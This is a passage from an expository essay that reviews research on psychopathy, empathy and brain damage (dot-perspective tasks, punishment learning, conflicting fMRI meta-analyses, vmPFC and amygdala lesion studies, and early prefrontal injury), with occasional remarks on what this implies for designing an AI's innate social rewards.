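In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018), Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers looked for the same gap between ability and habit in 106 male offenders at a high-security prison. Each man saw pictures of a room with dots on the walls and a cartoon figure who could sometimes see only some of the dots. In those cases, most people take a little longer to report how many dots they see themselves, apparently because they cannot help registering the figure's view. This delay was smaller in men with higher PCL-R scores. But when the men had to report how many dots the figure saw,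 their own view interfered about as much in high scorers as in anyone else. Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopaths can take another's perspective on purpose but tend not to do so automatically.

Psychologists disagree about what the dot task measures. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student research project, points out that replacing the figure with an arrow produces a similar delay, so people may be following a directional cue without thinking about what anyone can see. If so, psychopaths may be good at ignoring anything irrelevant to their task, which would still be a difference in attention but not a specifically social one.

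The brain scan evidence also conflicts. For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Jean Decety and colleagues asked 121 prisoners to imagine pain happening to themselves or to someone else. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, psychopathic prisoners activated the amygdala, the anterior insula and other regions involved in empathy when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined another person's. Telling them to think about someone else's pain therefore doesn't always restore the ordinary response, though telling them to "feel with" the person may work better. The problem may also be specific to fear. *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (Deming, Dargis and colleagues, 2020) reports reduced activity specifically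 for fear when psychopathic participants took the perspective of people with different emotions.

Boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits show a mixture of these patterns. *Thinking about Others' Minds* reviews evidence that such boys can work out what others think but may be less inclined to do so. *Feeling, caring, knowing* reports how much boys said they would care about the results of an aggressive act. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about the victim's feelings than comparison boys or autistic boys did. They also said they would care less about their own feelings, and they reported less fear. Boys who want to look tough might give the same answers, but taken at face value, the answers suggest a general weakness of emotional signals, such as the low arousal that Byrnes proposes, more than a fault confined to sympathy.

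### Punishment and the enjoyment of cruelty

Cameron Berg's claim that psychopaths learn poorly from punishment is based on a 2004 laboratory study by Blair and colleagues, which had broadly similar results. Offenders played a computer game in which responding to some symbols won points and responding to others lost them, in varying amounts. Psychopathic offenders kept responding to the losing symbols more than other offenders did. Larger rewards improved their choices in the usual way, but larger penalties did not.

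This game involves no other person, so it cannot directly reveal a fault in sympathy. It suggests that psychopaths have a weak punishment signal. If the same weakness makes hearing someone cry less unpleasant, a child who has it will learn less from his brother's crying after hitting him. The game does not show whether losing points felt less bad to the psychopaths or felt just as bad but they failed to learn from it. The difference matters to someone copying the human reward system, because the first fault would be in the reward function and the second in the learning algorithm.

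Evidence for a reversed reward comes mainly from people's own reports. In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) gave 505 online volunteers, mostly in the United States, one questionnaire about psychopathic traits and another about what they enjoy in dealing with people. Those with more psychopathic traits agreed more with items such as "I enjoy embarrassing others" (a correlation of 0.70) and less with items such as "I enjoy treating others fairly" (−0.45). Enjoyment of admiration was almost unrelated to total psychopathy score (0.05).

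The word "inverted" exaggerates the result. A correlation of −0.45 means high scorers enjoy kindness less than low scorers do, and most of them could still enjoy it to some extent. The two questionnaires also overlap. People who admit to callousness on one will probably admit to enjoying it on the other, which inflates the figure of 0.70. The participants were members of the public, few of whom would come near the clinical cut-off.

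Even so, these results fit poorly with the theory that low arousal explains everything. Low arousal should reduce all social rewards together, but enjoyment of kindness falls, enjoyment of admiration stays level and enjoyment of cruelty rises. A friend-or-enemy signal that is negative towards most people would explain the results on kindness and cruelty, but it should also reduce the pleasure of being admired, since few people want an enemy's approval. Byrnes could explain the enjoyment of cruelty with his separate "drive to feel feared".

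In a second experiment, Foulkes and colleagues used reaction times, which are harder to fake. They compared how quickly 110 people in the United Kingdom responded for a Facebook "Like" and for money. People with more of the interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, responded faster for the Like relative to money. Foulkes and colleagues speculate that approval is especially valuable to someone who uses others. If so, something like Byrnes's Approval Reward can be present, or even strong, in people with little sympathy. But the measure is a difference between two speeds, so a lack of interest in small sums of money would produce the same result.

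Brain scans also show a possible sign of reversal. When the psychopathic prisoners in Decety's experiment imagined another person in pain, activity rose in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards. They may have enjoyed the thought, but the activity doesn't prove it, because the ventral striatum also responds to events that are merely surprising or important.

### Brain scans and their contradictions

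For about two decades, the leading neurological theories held that the amygdala and vmPFC are underactive in psychopaths. In Blair's version, the amygdala fails to link harmful actions with the victim's distress, so the vmPFC never learns to give those actions a low value. Functional MRI can test for underactivity because it tracks changes in blood oxygen, which roughly indicate how active each part of the brain is.

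Two meta-analyses of such scans reached opposite conclusions. *A view behind the mask of sanity* (Poeppl et al., 2018) pooled 28 studies and found reduced activity in the right amygdala and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region high on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) pooled 25 studies and replicated none of the earlier paper's findings. It found increased activity in both regions, and reduced activity only in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people to detect important events and redirect their attention.

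Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Poeppl's team treated each peak of activity as a data point, so a study that reported many peaks could dominate the results. Deming and Koenigs instead weighted each comparison as a whole by its sample size. This difference matters because the experiment with the interacting hands supplied 109 of the 460 peaks in Deming and Koenigs's collection. Both methods use the locations of significant results, so studies that found no significant results don't affect the map.

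A later review, *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), also counted null results. It collected every test the reviewers could find of a relationship between psychopathy in adults and the middle of the frontal lobes, including the vmPFC. Of the 1,573 tests, from 101 studies, 85.4% showed no significant relationship. The significant results were scattered widely over the region.

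If psychopathy were unrelated to the frontal regions of the brain, and researchers published every analysis, about 5% of the tests would still be significant by chance. The actual share was nearly 15%. The excess could reflect a faint real effect, or researchers could have tried several analyses and reported the significant results. Small studies can miss real effects, but larger studies had only marginally fewer null results.

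Review articles have probably made many readers more confident in findings about the psychopathic brain than the experiments justify. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, compared studies of brain structure in PCL-R psychopathy with the reviews that summarise them. The reviews cited a significantly smaller proportion of null findings than the original studies reported. Reviews that recommended using the findings in court or in decisions about treatment were no more accurate than purely theoretical ones.

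Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher who co-authored both critical reviews, goes further in his 2025 book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, which attacks the diagnosis as a whole. In *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, published in Nautilus, he writes that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to brain abnormalities "of any kind", and he asks why so many scientists still describe it as a disorder of brain development.

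One possible reply from his opponents is that a total PCL-R score combines traits with opposite links to brain activity. In an experiment that *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes, people with more interpersonal and affective traits had less activity in the anterior insula and nearby regions when they imagined others in pain, while antisocial traits were associated with greater activity. Adding the two together could hide a real effect. This is a good reason to study callousness by itself, but opponents who give it also concede much of the complaint about the checklist.

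Some neuroscientists answer that the scattered peaks all belong to one connected network. They trace the connections on brain maps of healthy volunteers, so the method shows where a psychopath's unusual activity might spread but does not measure connections in psychopaths' brains.

Others defend the diagnosis on practical grounds. Song and colleagues note that psychopathy is associated with a higher risk of violence across many populations and measures, and a diagnosis can be useful to a parole board even if brain scans can't detect the condition. Critics fairly reply that a scale that gives points for past crimes ought to predict future ones. Losing the category would weaken the argument that caring is fragile less than the lack of a known difference in these people's brains does, because without one nobody can say whether the change was small.

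### Children with conduct disorder and people who donate kidneys

Brain scans of young people could in principle bring researchers closer to a cause, because life experience has had less time to affect the brain. So far, their results are also inconsistent. Nelson Aguiar, Vitacco and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits in adolescence*, describe a wide range of reported abnormalities that later studies have often failed to confirm. Such results are also hard to interpret. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review of the field, describes how adolescents with conduct disorder and callous traits showed a weaker amygdala response while judging cartoons about other people's feelings. The review notes that the analysis covered each trial as a whole, so the weaker response could have arisen when they first saw the picture or when they made the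 judgement.

Large studies are the best way to resolve contradictions between small ones. In 2024 the ENIGMA consortium, an international collaboration that pools brain scans, published a large study of conduct disorder. Young people with the disorder had, on average, a smaller cortical surface across much of the brain and smaller volumes in several deep structures, including the amygdala. The differences were modest and widespread, and no single region was missing. However, conduct disorder is diagnosed from behaviour, and many of the young people who have it are not callous.

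The neuroscientist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues studied people at the opposite extreme from psychopathy, who had given a kidney to a stranger. Their 2014 study found that the donors had a larger right amygdala than comparison subjects, that it responded more strongly to frightened faces, and that the donors were better at recognising fear. Sonne and Gash cite research of this kind for their claim that emotional processing is muted in psychopaths and enhanced in extreme altruists.

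If this is right, the two groups may lie at opposite ends of a dial like the one Byrnes described to Berg. That would fit a weak reward better than a missing one. But the idea relies on psychopaths having an underactive amygdala, which Deming and Koenigs failed to confirm. The donor samples were also small, and spending decades attending to other people's fear may itself make a person's amygdala unusual.

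### Whether anyone has found an innate cause

Nobody has yet identified an innate cause of psychopathy, but the experiments offer some evidence about what it might be like. Psychopaths usually know the moral rules, infer what others are thinking nearly as well as other people do, and can sometimes produce an empathic response on request, so a complete absence of that response looks unlikely for many of them. A weak empathic response, or a weak habit of attending to others, fits more of the results, and a taste for cruelty may exist alongside either. However, most of these experiments tested adults, in whom an original difference could have grown, faded or caused other differences over thirty or forty years.

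The scanner studies also looked mostly at the cortex and amygdala. In Byrnes's theory, these are learning regions, and the innate social rewards come from small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A single point in a typical functional scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers could easily miss a fault in a few thousand of them. The null results are therefore weak evidence against his theory and no evidence for it.

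The cause of psychopathy is probably small in terms of brain tissue, because two decades of scanning have revealed no large hole or shrunken region that people with psychopathy reliably share. It may not be small in terms of the reward function, where it could be anything from one low setting to a dozen altered drives. The mixed results on kindness, admiration and cruelty make a single setting seem a little too simple.

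## Ventromedial prefrontal and amygdala damage in adults

When an adult's character changes after a brain injury, researchers can compare the person before and after, because relatives know what the person was like earlier and a scan shows which tissue is gone. Researchers can't make that comparison for most people with psychopathy, who have been callous for as long as anyone can remember. The injury cases can show what happens to learned caring when an adult loses part of the brain's system for valuing options, but not whether someone would have come to care without that tissue.

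One of the most studied patients, a man known as EVR, was a successful professional with a happy marriage. When he was in his thirties, surgeons removed a large tumour from above his eye sockets, along with damaged tissue in and around the vmPFC. Afterwards he divorced twice and went bankrupt through reckless business ventures. In 1991 the neurologists Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported that he did at least as well as people without brain damage on tests of social knowledge, in which he had to think of ways out of awkward situations, foresee the consequences of acts and reason about moral dilemmas. Damasio later recalled that EVR, after producing plenty of good options, said he still wouldn't know what to do.

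In 1848 an iron bar pierced the frontal lobes of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. His case is a weaker example of personality change after frontal damage than textbooks suggest. The story that he became coarse and unreliable depends mostly on one doctor's brief account, and he later spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which must have taken a good deal of self-control.

Damasio called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy", but much of the harm fell on EVR himself. To explain the condition, Damasio proposed that past rewards and punishments teach people bodily reactions, which normally return when they consider a similar choice and make a bad option feel bad. In a 1990 experiment, he and his colleagues measured sweating, a sign of arousal, in patients with damage like EVR's. A loud noise made the patients sweat normally. Disturbing pictures did not when the patients only looked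 at them, but did when they had to comment on them.

### Moral dilemmas and divided money

Group studies can show whether EVR was typical. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with no brain damage. Using interviews and relatives' reports, a clinician had rated five of the six vmPFC patients as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

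In 13 of the scenarios, a harm that most people find horrible, such as smothering one's baby, would bring about a greater good, such as saving a group of people. The vmPFC patients' odds of approving the harm were about five times those of either comparison group. All six patients rejected the harm in each of eight other scenarios where it had no such justification, as when a parent abandons a baby to avoid caring for it.

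The patients approved of killing mainly where it saved lives, so their answers are not obviously callous. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients no longer feel horror at the killing but still know the rules, including the rule that saving more people is better. When the rules don't conflict, the patients answer like anyone else. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar results from other researchers.

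But moral dilemmas are a poor measure of concern for others. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is vital for memory, approved of sacrificing someone less often than healthy people did. This difference is not good evidence that amnesia made the patients kinder.

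In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with vmPFC damage refuse unfair offers unusually often, which costs them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that these refusals suggest too much emotion, whereas the patients' answers to moral dilemmas suggest too little, and that only the game had real consequences. Koenigs and colleagues had already proposed in 2007 that vmPFC damage blunts compassion and guilt and also weakens control over anger at a personal slight.

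Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex*, tried to measure how much weight six vmPFC patients gave to other people's payoffs. They used a standard kind of economic model, in which a person dislikes unequal outcomes in either direction:

value = own payoff − envy × (how far the other is ahead) − guilt × (how far I am ahead)

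The patients gave less to a partner than comparison subjects did and were less trustworthy when a partner had invested in them. In the model, a low weight on guilt explained both results. The patients had normal expectations of how other people would behave, so misjudging others does not account for their choices. "Guilt" here means only a dislike of having more than the partner, which could come from sympathy or from a wish not to look greedy.

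The formula also shows how a small change in a weight could produce a large change in behaviour. When someone is dividing 50 points, each extra point they give away loses them one point but narrows the gap by two. Their best choice is therefore to split the points evenly if their guilt weight is above one half, and to keep everything if it is below. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 would be enough to switch them from one to the other. Real people change less abruptly, because they choose somewhat erratically and have other motives, but a large change in a patient's behaviour still does not prove that the underlying weight changed by a large amount.

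Generous behaviour is also not always a sign of trust or kindness. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, one player could invest money in another, who then decided how much to return. The vmPFC patients invested more than the control subjects, but they treated a human partner and a random device alike, whereas the control subjects were warier of the human. When it was the patients' turn to repay an investor, they returned less than the control subjects did.

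### Squeezing a handle for a stranger

In most of these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a patient who gives little may just want money more. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking participants to give physical effort instead of money. It also included far more patients than earlier studies, with 25 who had vmPFC damage and 15 who had damage elsewhere, and compared them with 40 healthy people.

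Each participant repeatedly chose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handle, at 30 to 70% of their maximum strength, for two to ten credits. The credits became bonus money, which went half the time to the participant and half the time to a stranger whom the participant had met without learning their identity.

The vmPFC patients earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did. For the stranger, they earned 27% less than the healthy participants and 24% less than the patients with damage elsewhere. Lockwood and colleagues modelled the choices with a formula in which effort reduces the value of a reward:

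value = reward − K × effort²

Each person had one K for their own rewards and another for the stranger's. The vmPFC patients had almost the same K for themselves as the patients with other lesions, but their K for the stranger was about twice as high. When they chose to work for the stranger, they reached the required force 87% of the time, compared with 95% when working for themselves. Healthy people reached it about 97% of the time in both cases.

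This is good evidence that the vmPFC contributes to people's motivation to help, and that the patients were not merely tired or apathetic. It is weaker evidence about what they had lost, because nobody had tested them before their injuries. Working for an anonymous stranger's bonus is also very different from protecting the welfare of a son or daughter. Even the healthy participants worked harder for themselves than for others, so the patients had an exaggerated form of an ordinary bias.

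Patients' willingness to work varied with the exact location of the damage. Damage on the inner wall of the vmPFC was associated with less willingness to work for the stranger and more willingness to work for oneself. Within the vmPFC group, damage one to two centimetres further out had the opposite association. Lockwood and colleagues call the effect of the inner damage "antisocial", but that word is too strong because the task only measured willingness to squeeze a handle. The total size of a patient's lesion did not predict willingness to help.

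### Violence and crime after brain injury

Serious harm to others is rarer than stinginess, so studying it requires large groups. *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression* (Grafman, Schwab and colleagues, 1996) compared 279 American veterans who had penetrating head wounds from Vietnam with 57 uninjured veterans. About 14% of those with frontal lobe injuries got into fights or damaged property, compared with about 4% of the uninjured men. Veterans with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes were especially likely to be aggressive.

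Grafman and colleagues found that high scores on their aggression scale usually reflected verbal confrontations rather than physical assaults, and that the total size of the wound did not predict aggression. They did not report how aggressive the men had been before the war, so some of the difference may have existed before the injuries. About six in seven of the men with frontal injuries did not fight or break things, even though shrapnel had destroyed part of the brain region that neurologists most often blame for such behavior.

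Some people begin to commit crimes after a brain injury. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, found 17 published cases in which the crimes clearly began after the injury. The damage was in many different places, mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes, and no region was damaged in every case. Darby and colleagues therefore used lesion network mapping to look for a brain network that the damaged areas had in common.

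Researchers first trace a patient's lesion onto a standard brain. They then use scans of many healthy volunteers at rest to find other regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at the lesion's location. Because these regions normally work together, the lesion has probably disturbed all of them. The researchers repeat this for every patient and look for regions that appear in most of the resulting maps.

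According to Vanderbilt Health's *Network mapping provides insights into moral decision making*, all 17 lesions were connected to the lower orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and to the front of the temporal lobes. Sixteen were also connected to the vmPFC and to the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward. Darby and colleagues concluded that the network overlaps with regions for moral judgement, valuation and understanding other minds, but not with regions for empathy or self-control. A second set of 23 cases, in which the timing of the crimes was less certain, gave similar results.

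*Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026) seriously challenges this method. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues re-examined data from several such studies because addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy all seemed to have much the same network. According to VU Amsterdam, the method repeatedly uses one standard map of connections, so even randomly generated lesions produce the same general patterns. Averaging many scattered samples from a map mostly shows which regions have many connections.

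Defenders of the method say its results do differ between conditions. The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports that the researcher Siddiqi tried to break the method with strict tests, failed, and has since co-authored more than 30 papers that use it. Darby and colleagues had also compared their lesions with lesions that cause four other syndromes, and found a distinct pattern. This partly answers the criticism, because patterns shared by all the syndromes should cancel out in such a comparison. But *The origins of evil* used brain activity during tasks to trace networks for the same 17 lesions, and found only weak overlap between those networks.

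Even if the network is real, it is unclear whether the crimes reflect a loss of concern for others or poor self-control. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 61 people who had become aggressive after a lesion, 29 of them from Darby's earlier work. The lesions fell into two groups. One was connected to regions involved in motivation, and the other, which included the lesions of 25 people who had committed crimes, was connected to regions involved in restraint. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that poor self-control contributes to the crimes, whereas Darby's original analysis had suggested otherwise. The two teams share members, so this is more a disagreement about interpretation than a conflict between independent results. If Miller and colleagues are right, some of these patients may still care about the people they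 harm but be unable to restrain themselves.

Studies like this one start from people who offended, so they can't show how often such lesions lead to crime. Darby and colleagues mention Charles Whitman, who murdered 16 people after developing a brain tumour, but nobody wrote case reports about the people with similar tumours who hurt no one. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised this problem when the study came out. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Brain lesions and criminal behavior linked to moral decision making network* (2017) reports rates of violence or crime of about 9% after traumatic brain injury and 14% after frontal lobe injury. The 14% figure matches the one for the Vietnam veterans and may come from that study.

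### People without a working amygdala

The best-known person to have lost her amygdala is an American woman called SM. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, destroyed it on both sides of her brain. She shows almost no fear of snakes, spiders or haunted houses, and she stands unusually close to strangers. But she is friendly, and she has been the victim of violent crimes rather than the culprit. Her case counts against the theory that an underactive amygdala makes psychopaths callous, because losing the amygdala should then make people callous too.

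SM seems not to recognise danger in other people. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* describes a study in which three people with amygdala damage on both sides had trouble judging from faces whom to trust. This impairment makes a person easy to exploit, which is nearly the opposite of the psychopath's problem.

Urbach-Wiethe disease is unusually common in part of South Africa, and the patients there have more selective damage. According to Nautilus' *How your brain decides what matters*, the disease appears to destroy their basolateral amygdala, which receives and evaluates information from the cortex, but spare the rest of the amygdala. In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues had some of these patients play a trust game. The patients invested nearly twice as much in strangers as healthy people did.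 They did not expect more money back or consider people more trustworthy, and they took no unusual risks in a game without a partner. Van Honk and colleagues concluded that the patients no longer calculated what an investment would bring them.

A newer experiment casts doubt on describing patients with basolateral amygdala damage as generous. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) asked participants to list people they knew at different degrees of closeness and then divide money with each. Everyone gave less to more distant people, but the patients' giving fell more steeply. In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher says the patients were less generous overall, though still willing to help those closest to them. Differences in empathy, personality or number of friends did not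 explain the result.

An important difference between the two games is that only the investment may bring money back. Kalenscher and colleagues think that the basolateral amygdala adjusts generosity to the relationship and helps to settle conflicts between selfish and altruistic motives. That could explain both results, but an account that allows for both more and less giving needs to specify in advance which to expect. Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues found in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (2022) that the same kind of damage also makes people less willing to sacrifice one person for many, the reverse of the effect of vmPFC damage.

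None of these patients can show clearly what happens when an adult loses the amygdala, because Urbach-Wiethe disease is present from birth and SM's damage had probably begun by late childhood. Their lack of general callousness is more striking because they had to do some of their social learning with a damaged amygdala. In James Blair's theory, children learn through the amygdala that hurting others is bad. The theory could still be right if they learn this very early or through the spared parts of the amygdala. But the patients are evidence against the simpler idea that people need an intact amygdala to care about others.

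### Losing a value or losing its influence

Adults with vmPFC damage may have stopped caring, or they may still care in some sense without it affecting their choices. Suppose a woman with this damage agrees that her sister needs help moving house, says she will go, and stays at home. If the injury removed her concern, she should feel nothing when reminded of her sister's bad back. If she is still concerned but this no longer affects her choices, the reminder should make her feel sympathy, at least while she thinks about it.

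EVR fits the second description better. He managed his own affairs badly, though he presumably still wanted a home and an income. The sweating experiment also fits it, because the missing reaction returned when patients had to talk about the pictures. Similarly, the brains of psychopathic offenders responded more normally when Meffert's team told them to empathize with other people. But sweating doesn't necessarily show concern, since people can sweat at a gruesome picture without wishing anyone well.

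Koenigs's dilemmas do little to show whether patients care about others, because a patient who rejects abandoning a baby may just know that it is wrong. Patients' social knowledge is also not always as intact as EVR's. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 20 patients with such damage were worse than healthy people at reading emotion from nonverbal cues, so some apparent indifference may be a failure to notice what others feel.

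The handle experiment is the best evidence for an actual loss of concern. On every trial, the participants could see who would benefit and by how much, so they did not need to remember the stranger or read a face. The patients' motivation fell specifically when someone else stood to gain, whereas damage that stopped all values from influencing choice should also have made them work less for themselves. They still earned roughly three-quarters as much for the stranger as the control groups did.

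The two explanations therefore probably apply to different patients, or to different parts of the same lesion. EVR's tumour damaged a large area and may have disrupted every kind of decision, whereas damage confined to the inner wall may weaken the motive to help in particular. The explanations also cannot be fully separated, because caring is a lasting motivation. Someone who believes that others matter but is never motivated by that belief, even after a reminder, does not care about them. An experiment that gave patients such reminders and then measured how much they actually helped people they love would distinguish the explanations better than more imaginary dilemmas.

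### Large lesions and small drives

If Byrnes is right that the vmPFC and amygdala belong to the brain's learning system, this evidence mostly concerns that system rather than the innate drives someone might want to copy into a machine. Koenigs and colleagues note that the vmPFC sends signals to brainstem regions that produce the bodily responses in emotion. Damage to the vmPFC can break the link between the thought of a hurt friend and the innate reaction to it while leaving the reaction itself intact. The patients who still sweated at a loud noise are consistent with this. If the amygdala does contain innate drives, SM's case is more informative, though she mainly lost fear.

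The lesions are also very large. A burst artery or tumour in the frontal lobes can destroy many millions of neurons, while only a few thousand may drive one innate reaction. A patient may still care after a large cortical lesion because it missed those few thousand cells. If a patient does stop caring, so much else has been lost that the case can't show what a slight weakening of one reward would do.

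Timing also complicates the comparison, because a programmer would set an AI's sympathy reward before the AI had learned anything, and setting it too low would affect everything it learned afterwards. A patient injured at fifty can still rely on decades of habits, friendships and moral rules. Children with the same frontal damage have had much less time to acquire them. Frontotemporal dementia spreads through these regions over years and eventually destroys more of what an adult has learned.

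Injuries to the hypothalamus would be more relevant, but they are rare and hard to interpret. In 1969 the neurologists Alexander Reeves and Fred Plum described a young woman whose tumour had destroyed the ventromedial hypothalamus, close to where Byrnes guesses the social circuits are. She ate enormous amounts and attacked people. Her memory and thinking also deteriorated, and cells for hunger, aggression and several other drives are packed together in that area. We therefore cannot tell from her case what would happen to a person who lost only the reward for another's happiness.

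## Prefrontal damage in infancy and childhood

A child with a frontal injury from infancy has to do nearly all of their learning about other people with damaged tissue. Early injuries therefore test the value generator more directly than adult injuries do, because they can show whether caring develops at all when part of the brain circuitry is missing. But if Byrnes is right about the vmPFC, both early and adult injuries mostly test the learning system.

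A young brain can often shift work to healthy tissue, which is a reason to expect children to do better than adults after brain damage. *Annual Research Review* describes large studies of children whose brains were damaged on one side before six months of age. Their language was delayed at first but later reached the normal range, though new delays could appear at the next stage of learning. Outcomes were considerably worse if the damage was widespread or affected the frontal lobes.

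### Two adults injured before 16 months

In 1999 a team at the University of Iowa that included Antonio Damasio described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage as infants. The woman, subject A, was 15 months old when a vehicle ran over her. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to scolding or physical punishment. At 14 she entered the first of several treatment facilities. She stole from her family and other children, lied constantly, attacked people and was arrested several times for shoplifting. She became pregnant at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs.

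Surgeons removed a tumour from the right frontal lobe of the other patient, subject B, when he was three months old. In his first school years he had only mild trouble with his behaviour and with other children. By nine he lacked motivation and had occasional explosive outbursts, and he got much worse after high school, when he no longer had a timetable to follow. He ran up large debts, stole clumsily, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. He fathered a child and neglected his duties towards it. Neither patient expressed remorse, and both showed little empathy.

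Their upbringing is unlikely to explain their behavior. Both grew up in stable, middle-class homes with college-educated parents who gave them a lot of time, and both had well-adjusted siblings. Neither family had a history of neurological or psychiatric illness, and both patients had normal intelligence.

The team used a gambling game to test how the two patients learned from gains and losses. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry $1,250 in penalties per ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card but carry $250 in penalties, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually come to prefer the winning decks, and they start to sweat slightly before choosing from the losing ones. Both patients kept choosing the losing decks and never developed this anticipatory sweating, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally.

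Adults with vmPFC damage behave in much the same way, but the two patients knew less than those adults about moral and social rules. When the team asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, both reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds tend to. They also thought of few ways to settle a quarrel. EVR, who was injured in his thirties, did well on tests of this kind.

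The pair injured early in life also behaved worse than the more than 25 people the team had studied who were injured as adults, who seldom stole or attacked anyone and whose behavior mostly harmed themselves. The team also thought the pair felt less guilt, but called this an unmeasured clinical impression. A later comparison, *Impairments of emotion and real-world complex behavior following childhood- or adult-onset damage* (Anderson, Barrash and colleagues, 2006), supports the more cautious claim that the lasting problems after childhood damage were "at least as severe" as those after adult damage.

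Attempts to correct the two patients' behaviour failed. For subject A, these included medication and residential programmes that set fixed consequences for her behaviour. If her behaviour had simply resulted from parenting that was too lenient or inconsistent, the programmes should have helped at least a little.

### The seven patients in the Iowa registry

Two cases cannot show how often early frontal damage has such results. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) therefore examined every patient in the Iowa registry who had focal prefrontal damage acquired before about age five, no family history of serious mental illness and a parent available for interview. Seven patients met these criteria, and the earliest injury was a stroke before birth. The study compared them with seven people who had childhood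 damage elsewhere in the brain.

Six of the seven prefrontal patients had severe social problems. Five fitted the expected profile of poor social behaviour with roughly normal intelligence, while the sixth, a six-year-old girl with an IQ of 71, had broader cognitive problems. None of the three adults could live independently. The seventh patient, a girl of nine, sometimes threatened or hit her siblings but otherwise got on well at school and elsewhere. Nobody in the comparison group had severe social problems, though three of the children had mild ones. Both adults in that group had college degrees, jobs and spouses.

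Six out of seven against none out of seven is a striking difference for such small groups, but the clinician who rated the patients knew what the study was for. Parents' ratings of impulsiveness and unstable emotion largely agreed with the clinician's, but parents also knew about the injuries. Patients 4 and 5 closely match the 1999 pair in sex, cause and age at injury, so the series probably adds only five new cases.

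The scans also better support a link between severe impairment and early prefrontal damage in general than a link with vmPFC damage in particular. Anderson and colleagues graded the damage in ten parts of the frontal lobes. Three of the six severely impaired patients had no damage in the part labelled ventromedial, although this label is narrower than some definitions of the vmPFC, and two of the three had damage at the front tip of the frontal lobe. The only patient who had lost three-quarters or more of the ventromedial part on either side was the girl who turned out fairly well.

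Anderson and colleagues suggest that the girl's sex may have protected her, because her damage was on the right and social behaviour may depend more on the left side of the brain in females. She was also the oldest of the seven when injured, at just over five. It may also have been too soon to tell, since subject B had only mild difficulties until about the age at which the girl was assessed.

The extent of the damage is less certain in older cases. The series took its profile from J.P., a man whom Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton described in 1948. As a toddler he wandered more than a mile from home, and his father's whippings did not deter him. As a young man he stole cars for joyrides. Surgeons found no recognisable tissue where his right frontal lobe should have been. But when Ackerly presented the case, Leo Davidoff, a New York doctor, objected that fuller imaging might have revealed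 damage throughout the brain. *Early Bifrontal Brain Injury* raises the same doubt about two patients from 1990. It also reports on a child who was injured at 19 months and followed for eight years. The child had lasting deficits in IQ and planning, so early frontal damage does not always spare intelligence.

### Moral choices and age at injury

If the damage matters because it interrupts learning, earlier injuries should have larger effects. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues tested this in *Arrested development* (2014) with 50 imaginary scenarios. They compared people whose vmPFC was damaged in childhood or adolescence with people whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood and people with early damage elsewhere in the brain.

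The important scenarios were simple ones in which a person could gain by breaking a moral rule, such as by harming an annoying boss. Patients with early vmPFC damage approved of these acts more often than any other group. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), approval was highest among those injured before age five and lower among those injured during their school years. People injured as adults rarely approved, much like healthy people.

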